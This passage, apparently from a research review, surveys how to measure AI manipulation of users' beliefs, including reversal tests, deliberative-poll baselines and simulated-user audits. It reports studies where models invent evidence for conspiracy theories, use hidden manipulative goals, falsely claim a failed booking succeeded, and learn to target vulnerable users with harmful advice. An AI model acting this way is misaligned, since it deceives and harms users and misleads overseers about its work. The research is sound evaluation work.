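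One approach is to measure the assistant's conduct separately from its effect. Google DeepMind's researchers did this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In each country, they studied public policy, finance and health. They randomly assigned participants to one of three groups:

- **Explicit steering:** Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
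- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and its prompt told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **Cards:** participants turned over static cards that favored one side, without talking to an AI.

Conversations lasted at least five turns. Participants rated a belief or preference from 0 to 100 before and after, then had two chances to act on it.

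| Domain | What people rated | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy | Signing a petition | Donating part of a bonus |
| Finance | How to split a sum between a safe and a risky fund | Asking to see a financial adviser | Investing a bonus in the chosen split |
| Health | Preference between two food supplements | Agreeing to consult a health adviser | Giving up part of a bonus to try the supplement |

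Participants learned in the debrief that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or cards favored. For participants who were already on that side or at the midpoint, the researchers counted whether the belief grew stronger. These yes-or-no outcomes don't measure the size of each shift.

| Domain | Belief grew stronger | Belief flipped | Commitments |
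|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI groups above cards | Both AI groups above cards | Both AI groups above cards in principle; no clear difference for money |
| Finance | Explicit above non-explicit, and both above cards | Both AI groups above cards | Both AI groups above cards for money; no clear difference in principle |
| Health | Non-explicit below cards | Explicit above both other groups | No clear difference |

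To measure manipulative behavior, the researchers had another language model search the replies for eight cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They did this only for public policy, where they had checked that model's accuracy. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but the two kinds of steering did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's policy beliefs or led them to act. Explicit steering had an advantage on some measures in finance and health, so the researchers conclude that how often a model manipulates does not consistently predict whether it succeeds.

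The results for individual cues are harder to interpret. People were less likely to move to the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other people or made users doubt their surroundings. The model may have turned to fear when a user was already resisting, so this doesn't prove that fear is ineffective. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

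*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) also found little relation between an AI's conduct and its effect on users. In 1,035 conversations about everyday advice, eight of nine automated scores were unrelated to how much people's beliefs shifted.

The cards also affect the result. In the health studies, they were presented as reviews from focus groups and were unusually persuasive, while participants found the model repetitive. An assistant can therefore look harmless because the cards it is compared with are persuasive. Results also differed by country. Of the 24 follow-up comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 found significant differences, so results from one country may be a poor guide to another.

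A more basic weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as a cue. The eight cues leave out the selective use of true facts and include appeals to fear, which can be appropriate. An assistant that warns a user about carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler should probably frighten him. The judge should therefore also record whether each claim is accurate and relevant.

Counting cues is still worthwhile because it takes fewer conversations than measuring beliefs. Suppose the path-specific assistant uses a cue in 8.8% of replies and the default assistant in 4.4%. If replies were independent, about 500 replies per group would detect the difference with 80% power. With five replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the test needs about 180 conversations per group, compared with 964 people for an equivalence test with a 2-point margin.

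Errors by the judge increase the number of conversations needed. If the judge finds 80% of real cues and wrongly flags 3% of clean replies, the measured rates become 9.8% and 6.4%, and the comparison needs about 360 conversations per group. The tester still needs the belief questions, because an assistant that uses few cues may be very persuasive.

### Comparing with a process people accept

People who disagree about what users should believe may still agree on a fair way to form opinions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. A random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree with each other. The citizens then answer the same questions again.

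Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, climate, voting and the design of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans rate proposals on one topic before and after a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed that topic, and the rest talked about travel. The models acted as discussion partners, without instructions to persuade.

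Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The association was significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01), but there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities of the conversation.

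On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by 0.11 after AI conversations about politics and by 0.10 after those about chatbots. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. The rise in spread was also not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it may not come from discussing the topic. Even so, matching average shifts don't guarantee that individuals changed their opinions as they would have in a poll.

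A correlation can also miss a push of the same size for every proposal. Suppose a company would benefit from four proposals, and its assistant shifts users' support for them, measured from 0 to 100, as follows (the figures are invented).

| Proposal | Shift in the poll | Shift after talking to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | +5 |
| B | +3 | +3.5 |
| C | 0 | +2 |
| D | −3 | +0.5 |

The correlation is perfect, yet the assistant raised support for a proposal that left the poll's participants unmoved, and for one that they turned against. Fitting a line shows the problem:

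assistant's shift = *c* + *k* · poll's shift

Here *k* is 0.5, so the assistant has half the poll's effect, and *c*, the extra push in the company's favor, is 2. For *c* to have this meaning, the tester must code every proposal so that a positive shift benefits the company. Some DeliberationBench proposals would suit this check, such as whether chatbots should use people's past conversations without informing them. Hewitt and colleagues consider differences from the polls especially worrying when they benefit the model's maker.

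The researchers also acknowledge that the standard is imperfect. Someone has to choose the experts and the reading material, the data are all American, and polls go out of date. They left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. An assistant might also inform people better than a poll does, so a difference between their effects is a reason to investigate rather than proof of manipulation. For these reasons, they advise against training models to match the polls.

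No deliberative poll covers a question as specific as one man's electricity bill, but a tester could run a small substitute in which a few hundred people read a balanced brochure about heat pumps and discuss it with a moderator. This would be expensive, but it would show whether the default assistant, which sets the training's standard for natural beliefs, leads people to views that careful discussion doesn't.

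### Arguing for falsehood as well as truth

An assistant that changes minds by giving people good evidence should convince them of true claims more easily than false ones. Costello and colleagues tested this in four experiments where an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory. The 3,996 American participants all initially rated their belief in the theory between 25 and 75.

GPT-4o without its safeguards was about as persuasive when arguing for conspiracy theories as when arguing against them, and so was the standard version. One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior, and 99% confident after standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. Their confidence fell to 10% after a second AI conversation corrected the false claims.

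In the fourth experiment, the researchers used newer models with their normal safeguards but gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (second experiment) | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
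| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it usually argued against the theory even when told to support it, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. So a model can be much better at promoting truth than falsehood, but most of the models tested were not.

Participants were poor judges of which kind of conversation they had been in. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 and 3.84 out of 5). They also reported learning more from the arguments for the theories, and their trust in AI rose more after those conversations.

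Truth did have an advantage on some measures. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the share who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 8.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Measuring only average belief would have missed both differences.

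Checking individual claims isn't enough to detect manipulation, because an assistant can mislead people with true statements. In the third experiment, GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, and it failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it should have. When it did argue, its effect was still 64% as large as the standard model's. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments.

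Misleading people with true statements is known as paltering. An assistant could do it by describing only houses where a heat pump cut the bill and leaving out similar houses where it didn't. The tester should therefore check whether the evidence as a whole supports the conclusion, as well as whether each statement is true.

A debriefing can help with this test, because correcting false claims should remove beliefs that rest on them but leave beliefs that rest on good evidence. In the fourth experiment, everyone had a second conversation in which GPT-4o looked for false claims in the first. This reversed the effect of arguing for the theories and preserved the effect of arguing against them, as one would expect if the arguments for the theories had misled people and the arguments against them had informed people.

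However, the correction is itself an attempt at persuasion, and it overshot in both experiments, by 3.2 points in the second. Participants in the second experiment had also read, before the correction, that the AI may have used false information, which made the expected answer obvious. A tester can estimate the correction's own effect by giving it to people who discussed the same theory with a neutral assistant. Even then, correcting false claims won't undo the effect of paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

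The comparison only works for statements that the tester knows to be true or false. The tester can use "A heat pump would cut my heating bill" if an engineer has surveyed the house, but can't use a preference for quiet heating, because a preference is neither true nor false.

### Showing users the tactics

Influence that depends on being hidden should weaken when users can see it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money toward high-risk investments. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden goal it might serve.

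Beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the hidden goal without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them. The 12-point difference may not all be due to manipulation, because participants who saw the disclosures also learned which answer the researchers expected. They may have changed their ratings less to avoid looking gullible.

The disclosures could also have made people reject good advice along with bad. Average agreement that the assistant had good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a short general warning that identified no tactics halved the effect of AI persuasion, so the detailed labels may have added less than they seem to. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, labels and explanations together, so they can't tell how much each contributed.

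Regression to the mean also affects the result. The researchers offered each participant the topics on which their belief and confidence were lowest, so ratings would probably have drifted upward anyway. Such drift affects the reported 78% reduction, though it doesn't bias the 12-point difference between the randomly assigned groups. If drift accounted for 3 points in each group, the disclosures would have removed 12 of the remaining 12.3 points, or 98%.

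A better design would add an honest assistant, with and without labels. Its labels would look the same as the other assistant's and appear equally often, so the researchers would have to tell participants afterward that the honest assistant's labels were false. The results might look like this (invented figures).

| Average belief shift | Without labels | With labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
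| Assistant with a hidden goal | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Honest assistant | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Here, 5 of the 12 points would reflect general distrust or a wish to give the expected answer, and the other 7 would come from exposing real tactics. If belief shifts have a standard deviation of 24 points, roughly what Smith and colleagues found, detecting that 7-point difference with 80% power requires about 370 people in each of the four groups.

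A path-specific assistant's replies are hard to label. Smith and colleagues took their labels from a plan that the manipulative assistant wrote before each reply, in which it chose a tactic. An assistant without instructions to manipulate has no such plan. When the researchers tried to label replies from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately, and an automated classifier hardly agreed with the annotators. For now, disclosure is therefore better suited to the positive control, whose tactics the tester has chosen.

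Secrecy is also an imperfect sign of manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats it as a useful proxy that can sometimes backfire. A charity's chatbot may openly try to make people feel guilty and still succeed. An assistant may hide its commission on heat pumps but give a completely accurate account of the grant. Users who later learn about the commission have no reason to stop believing that the grant exists.

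### What bears on a claim about incentives

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes four aspects of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It defines incentives using the same concept of a control incentive as Farquhar and colleagues. Training with a path-specific objective is meant to remove that incentive, so even if it succeeds, the assistant may still manipulate in other senses. Counting cues, comparing shifts with a poll and disclosing tactics mostly provide evidence about the other three aspects.

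An assistant could therefore do badly on all of these tests without having a control incentive. It might create false urgency out of a habit from earlier training, even though doing so no longer earns reward. Whether such a side effect does harm depends on how stable the user's beliefs are.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the bonus for a high rating of heat pumps leads an ordinary assistant to mention the grant at every opportunity. The grant is real, a fair discussion would probably cover it, and disclosure wouldn't change anyone's mind about it. The assistant would look purely informative, even though it chose what to mention for its effect on users' beliefs.

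The reversal test, which rewards one copy of the assistant for raising a belief and another for lowering it, is the most direct of the available tests. Adding the comparison of truth and falsehood makes it more informative. The tester picks some statements known to be true and some known to be false, then fits

belief shift = *d* + *i* · *r* + *e* · *t*

where *r* is +1 if the copy earned a bonus for raising the belief and −1 if it earned one for lowering it, and *t* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The coefficient *i* measures influence that follows the reward, *e* measures movement toward the truth, and *d* is drift common to all conditions. In this invented example, *d* is zero.

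| Training and bonus | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, bonus for raising the belief | +10 | +2 |
| Ordinary, bonus for lowering the belief | −2 | −10 |
| Path-specific, bonus for raising the belief | +4 | −4 |
| Path-specific, bonus for lowering the belief | +4 | −4 |

For the ordinary copies, *i* is 6 and *e* is 4. For the path-specific copies, *i* is 0 and *e* is still 4. Users of the path-specific copies do change their minds, but only toward the truth, and the bonus makes no difference. If *e* had fallen to 1, the training would have removed the influence that follows the reward but also made the assistant much less informative. A test that only penalized belief shifts would have rated that worse assistant higher.

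The formula assumes the bonus has an equally strong effect for true and false statements. GPT-4o's results with the accuracy rule suggest this may not hold for an assistant that avoids lying, so the tester should also report the gap between copies separately for each kind of statement.

Counting cues in the same conversations would help explain what remains. If the path-specific copies use more cues than the default assistant, but at the same rate whichever belief earns the bonus, the likely cause is a habit or a side effect. If their cues favor the belief that earns the bonus, the training has probably left some of the incentive in place.

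The test result also depends on how persuasive the model is. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that a system with little power to change people will often have no incentive to try. If a small model's ordinary copies show no influence that follows the reward, they may be too unpersuasive to gain reward that way. A developer who then applies the same training to a more persuasive model has to run the test again.

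## Auditing with simulated users

Repeating a human trial for every new version of an assistant is slow and expensive, so developers often test on simulated users instead. A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person in conversation with the assistant. These tests cost very little, and bad advice from the assistant harms nobody. However, they measure the assistant's effect on a language model, and comparisons with real people show that the effect on people can differ from this by more than the 2-point margin of the heat-pump trial.

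### The procedure

An audit of the heat-pump belief could run like this:

1. Survey a few thousand real people once, without any conversation. Ask how they rate the statement, how sure they are and how much they know about heating. Each set of answers becomes one persona.
2. Give a persona to the model that plays the user, and let it talk to the path-specific assistant. Then start afresh with the same persona and the default assistant.
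3. Ask the simulated user for a rating before and after each conversation, on the same scale that people would use.
4. Repeat all this with copies of the assistant trained on opposite rewards, as in the reversal test.
5. Have people read the transcripts in which the rating moved a long way, mixed with a random sample of the others. The readers shouldn't know which assistant wrote the replies.

In a human trial, answering the rating question once can change the second answer. With a simulated user, the tester can avoid this by asking the question in a copy of the conversation, recording the answer and deleting the copy. The original conversation continues without the question, so the tester can collect a rating after every reply.

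Language models answer differently from one run to the next, so each persona should have several conversations with each assistant. The persona is still the unit of analysis, because 20,000 conversations with 500 personas contain only 500 sets of starting beliefs. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, so the simulated conversations should look as much like real ones as possible.

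Human readers are worth using because they can notice problems that automated checks miss. Before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some expert testers had reported that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

### What simulation makes possible

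Simulated users make large audits practical. For *CogManip* (2026), Yue, Yan and colleagues tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios each, on subjects such as shopping, life planning and emotional support. Another model then scored the 13,000 conversations for 15 manipulation strategies. Few developers could recruit 13,000 people to compare models they might never release.

A tester can also simulate as many users of a rare type as necessary. If 2% of users are unusually easy to influence, a human trial with 964 people per group will include only about 19 of them in each group, too few to learn much from, while a simulated audit can include 1,000. Simulations can cover situations that no ethics board would allow in a trial, such as one where a user tempted to take drugs again asks the assistant whether one more time would matter.

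Testers can replay a simulated user's conversation exactly, which is impossible in a human trial. Suppose the simulated man with the electricity bill loses interest in a cheaper tariff after the assistant's fourth reply. The tester can go back to that point, swap in the default assistant's reply and let the conversation continue. Once repeated runs have averaged out the model's randomness, any difference in his final rating comes from that one reply. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same advantage for survey experiments, where researchers can observe one simulated respondent both with and without a treatment and subtract one result from the other.

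Auditors can also splice two replayed runs together to estimate the path-specific effect, which no human trial can measure. But this works only if the model simulating the user keeps its assigned opinion when given a persuasive reply.

### An assistant that learned whom to manipulate

The best-known demonstration with simulated users is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the tool for booking a user's trip failed, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, since the user couldn't see the error. In another, users talked about harmful urges, such as drug use or violence, and the assistant learned to encourage those urges because users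 gave encouragement a thumbs-up.

Real users probably would not all reward such advice, so the researchers then made only a small minority do so. They described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when the vulnerable group made up just 2% of users, the trained assistant encouraged harmful behavior in that group and gave the others sensible advice. Two users who differed only in this description received opposite replies.

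An average over all users would hide most of this harm. A better test compares the assistant's replies within pairs of personas that differ in only one trait. The researchers found that targeting didn't depend on the word "gullible", so the test should express the trait in several ways, including some where the assistant has to infer it from how the persona writes.

Scores on standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language often barely changed after training, and didn't change at all in the experiment where 2% of users were vulnerable. Two attempts to prevent the behavior had little success. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful advice. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about the error but started talking users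 out of their trips, which is harder to notice.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how many real people would do so, but it is good evidence that an assistant will learn in training to target such people if they exist and it can recognise them. Williams and colleagues cite the method of Farquhar and colleagues among the proposed remedies, but doubt that any of these is enough without unrealistic assumptions. The code for the experiment is public, so a developer could train a path-specific copy in the same settings and check whether the targeting disappears.

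Later research suggests that targeting depends on what the assistant can see. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to comfort simulated users and rewarded it based on the users' emotional reactions. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The assistant didn't know which ones, and their opening messages contained few clues. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of these users from 0 to 50%, then tested the assistant on 1,000 real posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge who is at fault in a quarrel.

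Before this training, the model cleared 34% of the at-fault posters of blame. After training, that figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 points in the share of users who wanted validation, and stayed about the same when no users did. The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who weren't about as well as before, but it became more likely to side with both groups. The share of at-fault posters cleared of blame rose almost as much among those who asked to be told if they were wrong (11 points) as among those who didn't ask (13 points).

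When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the assistant treated users differently depending on that goal. At least 96% of the time, it sided with users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and it became stricter with most of the others.

An audit should therefore compare vulnerable users with ordinary ones, and both groups with users of the default assistant. Without the second comparison, a change that affects both groups equally would look like an absence of targeting.

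### How well simulated users match people

All these results depend on simulated users responding roughly as people would. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested this assumption for individual people. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models then each simulated every participant, using that person's background, personality scores and first opinion, along with the same comments.

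When given the real first opinions, five of the six models showed no statistically significant lean in either direction. But their predictions for individuals were off by 0.64 to 0.90 of a step on a five-step scale. If one step corresponds to 25 points on the heat-pump scale, that is an error of 16 to 23 points per person. These errors only partly cancel in an average. GPT-5.2, one of the five models with no significant lean, still had an average error equivalent to about 1.8 points, which would use up nearly all of a 2-point margin.

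The models also chose the neutral position more often than people did, and strong opinions less often. Their positions changed more often than people's, but usually by a small amount, whereas people tended either to keep their position or to move further. An audit with simulated users will therefore probably overestimate how many users shift at all and underestimate how many shift a long way. An assistant that shifts a few people by 40 points could look like one that shifts many people slightly.

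The simulation failed when the models had to predict what participants thought before reading anything, instead of being given their real opinions. All six models predicted a distribution of initial opinions unlike the real one, and their predictions of later opinions were then wrong as well. Including age, education and personality scores made no consistent difference. A persona such as "a 45-year-old teacher from Leeds" is therefore a poor substitute for that teacher's actual rating, so the procedure above starts with a survey.

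The wording of the statement matters too. Versions of Gemini 3 Flash that read a statement in favour of a universal basic income lowered their support by 0.54 of a step after the comments, while versions that read the opposite statement hardly changed their views. People shifted by similar amounts under both wordings. A tester can guard against this by using both wordings of each statement.

Shen and colleagues gave four models an easier task, using PUPPET, their dataset of real conversations about everyday advice. The models read the whole transcript, including everything the person had written, along with the person's first rating, and predicted the second. The correlation between predicted and actual belief shifts was between 0.38 and 0.46, depending on the model and on whether it also saw a profile of the person. The predictions were clearly better than chance, but not much use for individuals.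 Guessing the average shift for everybody would give a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the real shifts, compared with 20 for the best model.

The average prediction was off by between −1.6 and +2.8 points. This error cancels when a tester compares two assistants if it is the same for both. It wasn't the same for one of the models, Llama 3.1, which overestimated shifts more when the assistant had a harmful hidden goal than when it had a benign one. Predictions were most accurate for personalised conversations with a harmful goal and least accurate for personalised conversations with a benign one. A path-specific assistant has no instructions to push anyone, so models may well predict shifts in its conversations badly.

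Detectors of manipulation did even worse. Eight of the nine automated scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief shift, and the ninth, an overall rating of how persuasive the assistant was, reached 0.14. These figures ignore the direction of the shifts, so they may understate a real relationship, but the persuasiveness rating reached only about 0.10 when direction was included. The detectors may still be good at their intended job of finding manipulative language, but testers shouldn't use them to decide which transcripts contain a large shift.

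Simulated users can also be compared with people on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, who publicly mark replies that changed their mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies to the same posts, one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GLM-4.7 mostly rejected arguments that had worked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly accepted ones that had failed, so whether an assistant looks harmless could depend on which model simulates the user.

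The models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of authority. They also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people responded better to new material. An audit could therefore underestimate the influence of an assistant that relies on guilt or reassurance.

### Simple checks on a simulator

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, devised checks that need no human participants. In one, the persuader only repeats "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" in every turn, which shouldn't persuade anyone much. But ordinary simulated users moved about 8 points further on a 100-point scale in response to this repetition than when GPT-5 made real arguments. One simulated user's agreement that governments should have the right to censor the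 internet rose from 3 to 92, even though the persuader had kept repeating that the proposition was false.

Another check compares arguments for and against the same claim. A simulated user who strongly opposed voting rights for felons moved 92 points when GPT-5 argued in favor, while one who strongly supported them didn't move at all when it argued against. Averaged over 27 claims, the difference between the two directions was 15 points for ordinary simulated users. In the reversal test, if simulated users move up but not down, the copy of the assistant rewarded for lowering the belief will seem to have no influence, and the gap between the copies will be too small.

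Moore and colleagues also built a simulated user with a small network of linked beliefs, each with a probability that the program updates after every message. The language model only interprets the messages and writes the replies. This user's beliefs changed less in response to repetition than to real arguments, and the difference between directions fell to about 8 points. When the researchers ranked six persuaders, repetition came second with the ordinary simulated users and last with the new ones.

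The new version looks clearly better on these checks, but the evidence that it resembles people is weaker. A language model rated its behavior about as human-like as real participants' behavior (81 compared with 80). But when the researchers compared its beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar positions, it was barely more accurate than ordinary simulated users. It also needs a separate network for every claim, so an audit with thirty topics would take a lot of work.

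### Simulated users in tests of AI agents

Developers also use simulated customers to test agents that change flight bookings or handle returned goods. These tests are easier to check, because the agent either completes the task or doesn't. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 such tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too polite and too alike. They gave all their details at once and rarely complained about mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated the agent too generously. When GPT-5.1 played the customer, its overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. An assistant trained on such ratings would get approval that real users wouldn't give, and an audit that used these simulators would miss users who argue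 back.

Changing the simulator can change the result even when the agent stays the same. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and tried four models as the customer. The success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. They then chose 18 tasks on which the agent had averaged 50% success with simulated customers. With Americans as customers, it averaged a similar 45%, but the gaps were larger on some tasks. The agent succeeded with 31% of people on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with only 39% on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

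The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of standard American English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 20 percentage points for the first group and 12 for the second. Simulations may be least accurate for groups that are hard to recruit, although the ability to include those groups is one reason to use simulated users.

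A good score on a test of simulators doesn't guarantee a good simulator either. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged simulated users in ten ways, such as changing their goal or telling them to accept broken work. Three existing sets of quality measures detected only five or six of the ten faults, and their combined scores rose when users accepted broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, though the team designed them after seeing where the others failed. Auditors of belief change could run a similar test by secretly instructing some simulated users never to change their rating and others to agree with everything. If the checks on the simulator miss these faults, they need improving before the audit begins.

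### When one simulator trains the assistant and judges it

A developer who used a simulator to calculate the path-specific score during training can conveniently reuse it for the audit. But then an error in the simulator that spoils the training can also keep the audit from detecting the damage.

In the electricity-bill example, the path-specific score should be 60% for the cheaper tariff and 10% for the soothing reply. Suppose the developer shows the simulator the soothing reply and instructs it to respond as a man who still thinks his bill is too high, but it presses thumbs-up 70% of the time because the reply sounds kind. The soothing reply then scores higher than the cheaper tariff, 70% to 60%, and training makes the assistant more soothing.

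In the audit, the same model plays the man again. When asked whether his bill is too high, it repeats the opinion in its instructions and reports almost no change. Real customers would have ended up believing their bill was normal. The assistant passes because the simulator overreacted to soothing words when it gave the thumbs-up and underreacted to them when it rated the belief.

Even random errors become a problem once training starts, because training favours any reply that scores well, including those that score well by mistake. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this "user-simulator hacking". Agents that trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards sooner than those that trained with a more varied one, but their performance got worse when a different model played the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports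 a similar problem. Assistants trained with role-playing models were at most 1 point behind the best assistant when role-playing models tested them, but 2.2 points behind when the test used a model fine-tuned to simulate users. The best assistant had trained with that fine-tuned model, which could explain part of the gap, but it also came first with another fine-tuned simulator that was new to all the assistants.

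The minimum precaution is to audit with simulators that played no part in training. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested its agents with nine such simulators, and the improvements held with all of them. This makes it unlikely that the agents had only learned the quirks of one simulator. It doesn't rule out errors that all language models share, and Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with each other considerably more than with people. If all the simulators underestimate the effect of reassurance on users, the audit will miss an assistant that relies on reassurance to influence them.

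The model that scores the transcripts should be independent too. In *CogManip*, GPT-4o played the user, scored the assistant's manipulation and judged how well the user had resisted. The correlation between manipulation and resistance was −0.89, so manipulation seemed very effective. With real people, PUPPET found almost no relationship between detectors' scores and belief shifts. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Yue and colleagues averaged over many conversations, which removes noise and strengthens correlations. But a strong correlation is almost inevitable when one model writes the user's lines and then scores both the manipulation and the user's resistance from the same transcript.

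Zhang and colleagues also used their simulator as a judge, but they added a judge from another model family and had two people label 150 of the replies. Where the two people agreed, both automated judges matched them at least 96% of the time. The test posts came from real people, and other readers had judged who was at fault, so errors in the simulator couldn't affect those verdicts.

### Correcting a large simulation with a small human sample

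A tester doesn't have to choose between a biased simulation and an expensive trial. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, uses a small human sample to estimate how wrong the simulation is and then corrects the large one. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) deals with this kind of correction for surveys. For one assistant, the estimate is

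corrected shift = average simulated shift (many personas) + average of (real shift − simulated shift) (few people).

The second average requires a simulated version of each person in the human sample, starting with the same belief as that person. In a hypothetical example, a tester simulates 20,000 personas with each assistant and recruits 500 people per group.

| Average belief shift | Path-specific | Default | Difference |
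|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 simulated personas | +2.6 | +2.2 | +0.4 |
| Simulated versions of the 500 people | +2.5 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| The 500 people themselves | +4.3 | +2.4 | +1.9 |
| Correction (people minus their simulated versions) | +1.8 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Corrected estimate | +4.4 | +2.3 | +2.1 |

The simulator estimates the default assistant's effect almost correctly but underestimates the path-specific assistant's effect by 1.8 points. To calculate the uncertainty, suppose that the standard deviation is 15 points for real shifts and 6 points for simulated shifts, and that the correlation between a person's real and simulated shifts is 0.4.

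| Method | Difference | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | +0.4 | +0.3 to +0.5 |
| People alone | +1.9 | +0.3 to +3.5 |
| Combined | +2.1 | +0.7 to +3.5 |

The assistant would easily pass a test with a 2-point margin if it were judged by the simulation alone. The simulation's interval is very narrow because 20,000 personas leave hardly any sampling error, but it doesn't include the simulator's bias. The combined estimate shows a push that may well exceed the margin.

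The combined interval is only slightly narrower than the one from people alone. With a very large simulation, the number of people needed falls by a factor of 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between real and simulated shifts. For the equivalence test that needed 964 people per group, this gives:

| Correlation between real and simulated shifts | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 964 |
| 0.2 | 925 |
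| 0.4 | 810 |
| 0.6 | 617 |
| 0.8 | 347 |

With the correlations found in PUPPET, a tester would need roughly 14% to 21% fewer participants. That estimate is probably optimistic for two reasons. The models in PUPPET were given what the real person wrote, while a simulator has to generate it. The analysis also uses each person's first rating already, so the simulator helps only by predicting what the first rating doesn't.

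If the simulated shifts had no correlation with the real ones, the simple formula would increase the number of people needed by 16%, because subtracting the simulated shifts would add their noise to the real ones. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by multiplying the simulated shifts by a weight estimated from the data. The weight approaches zero when the simulated shifts don't predict the real ones, so the result is about the same as using people alone.

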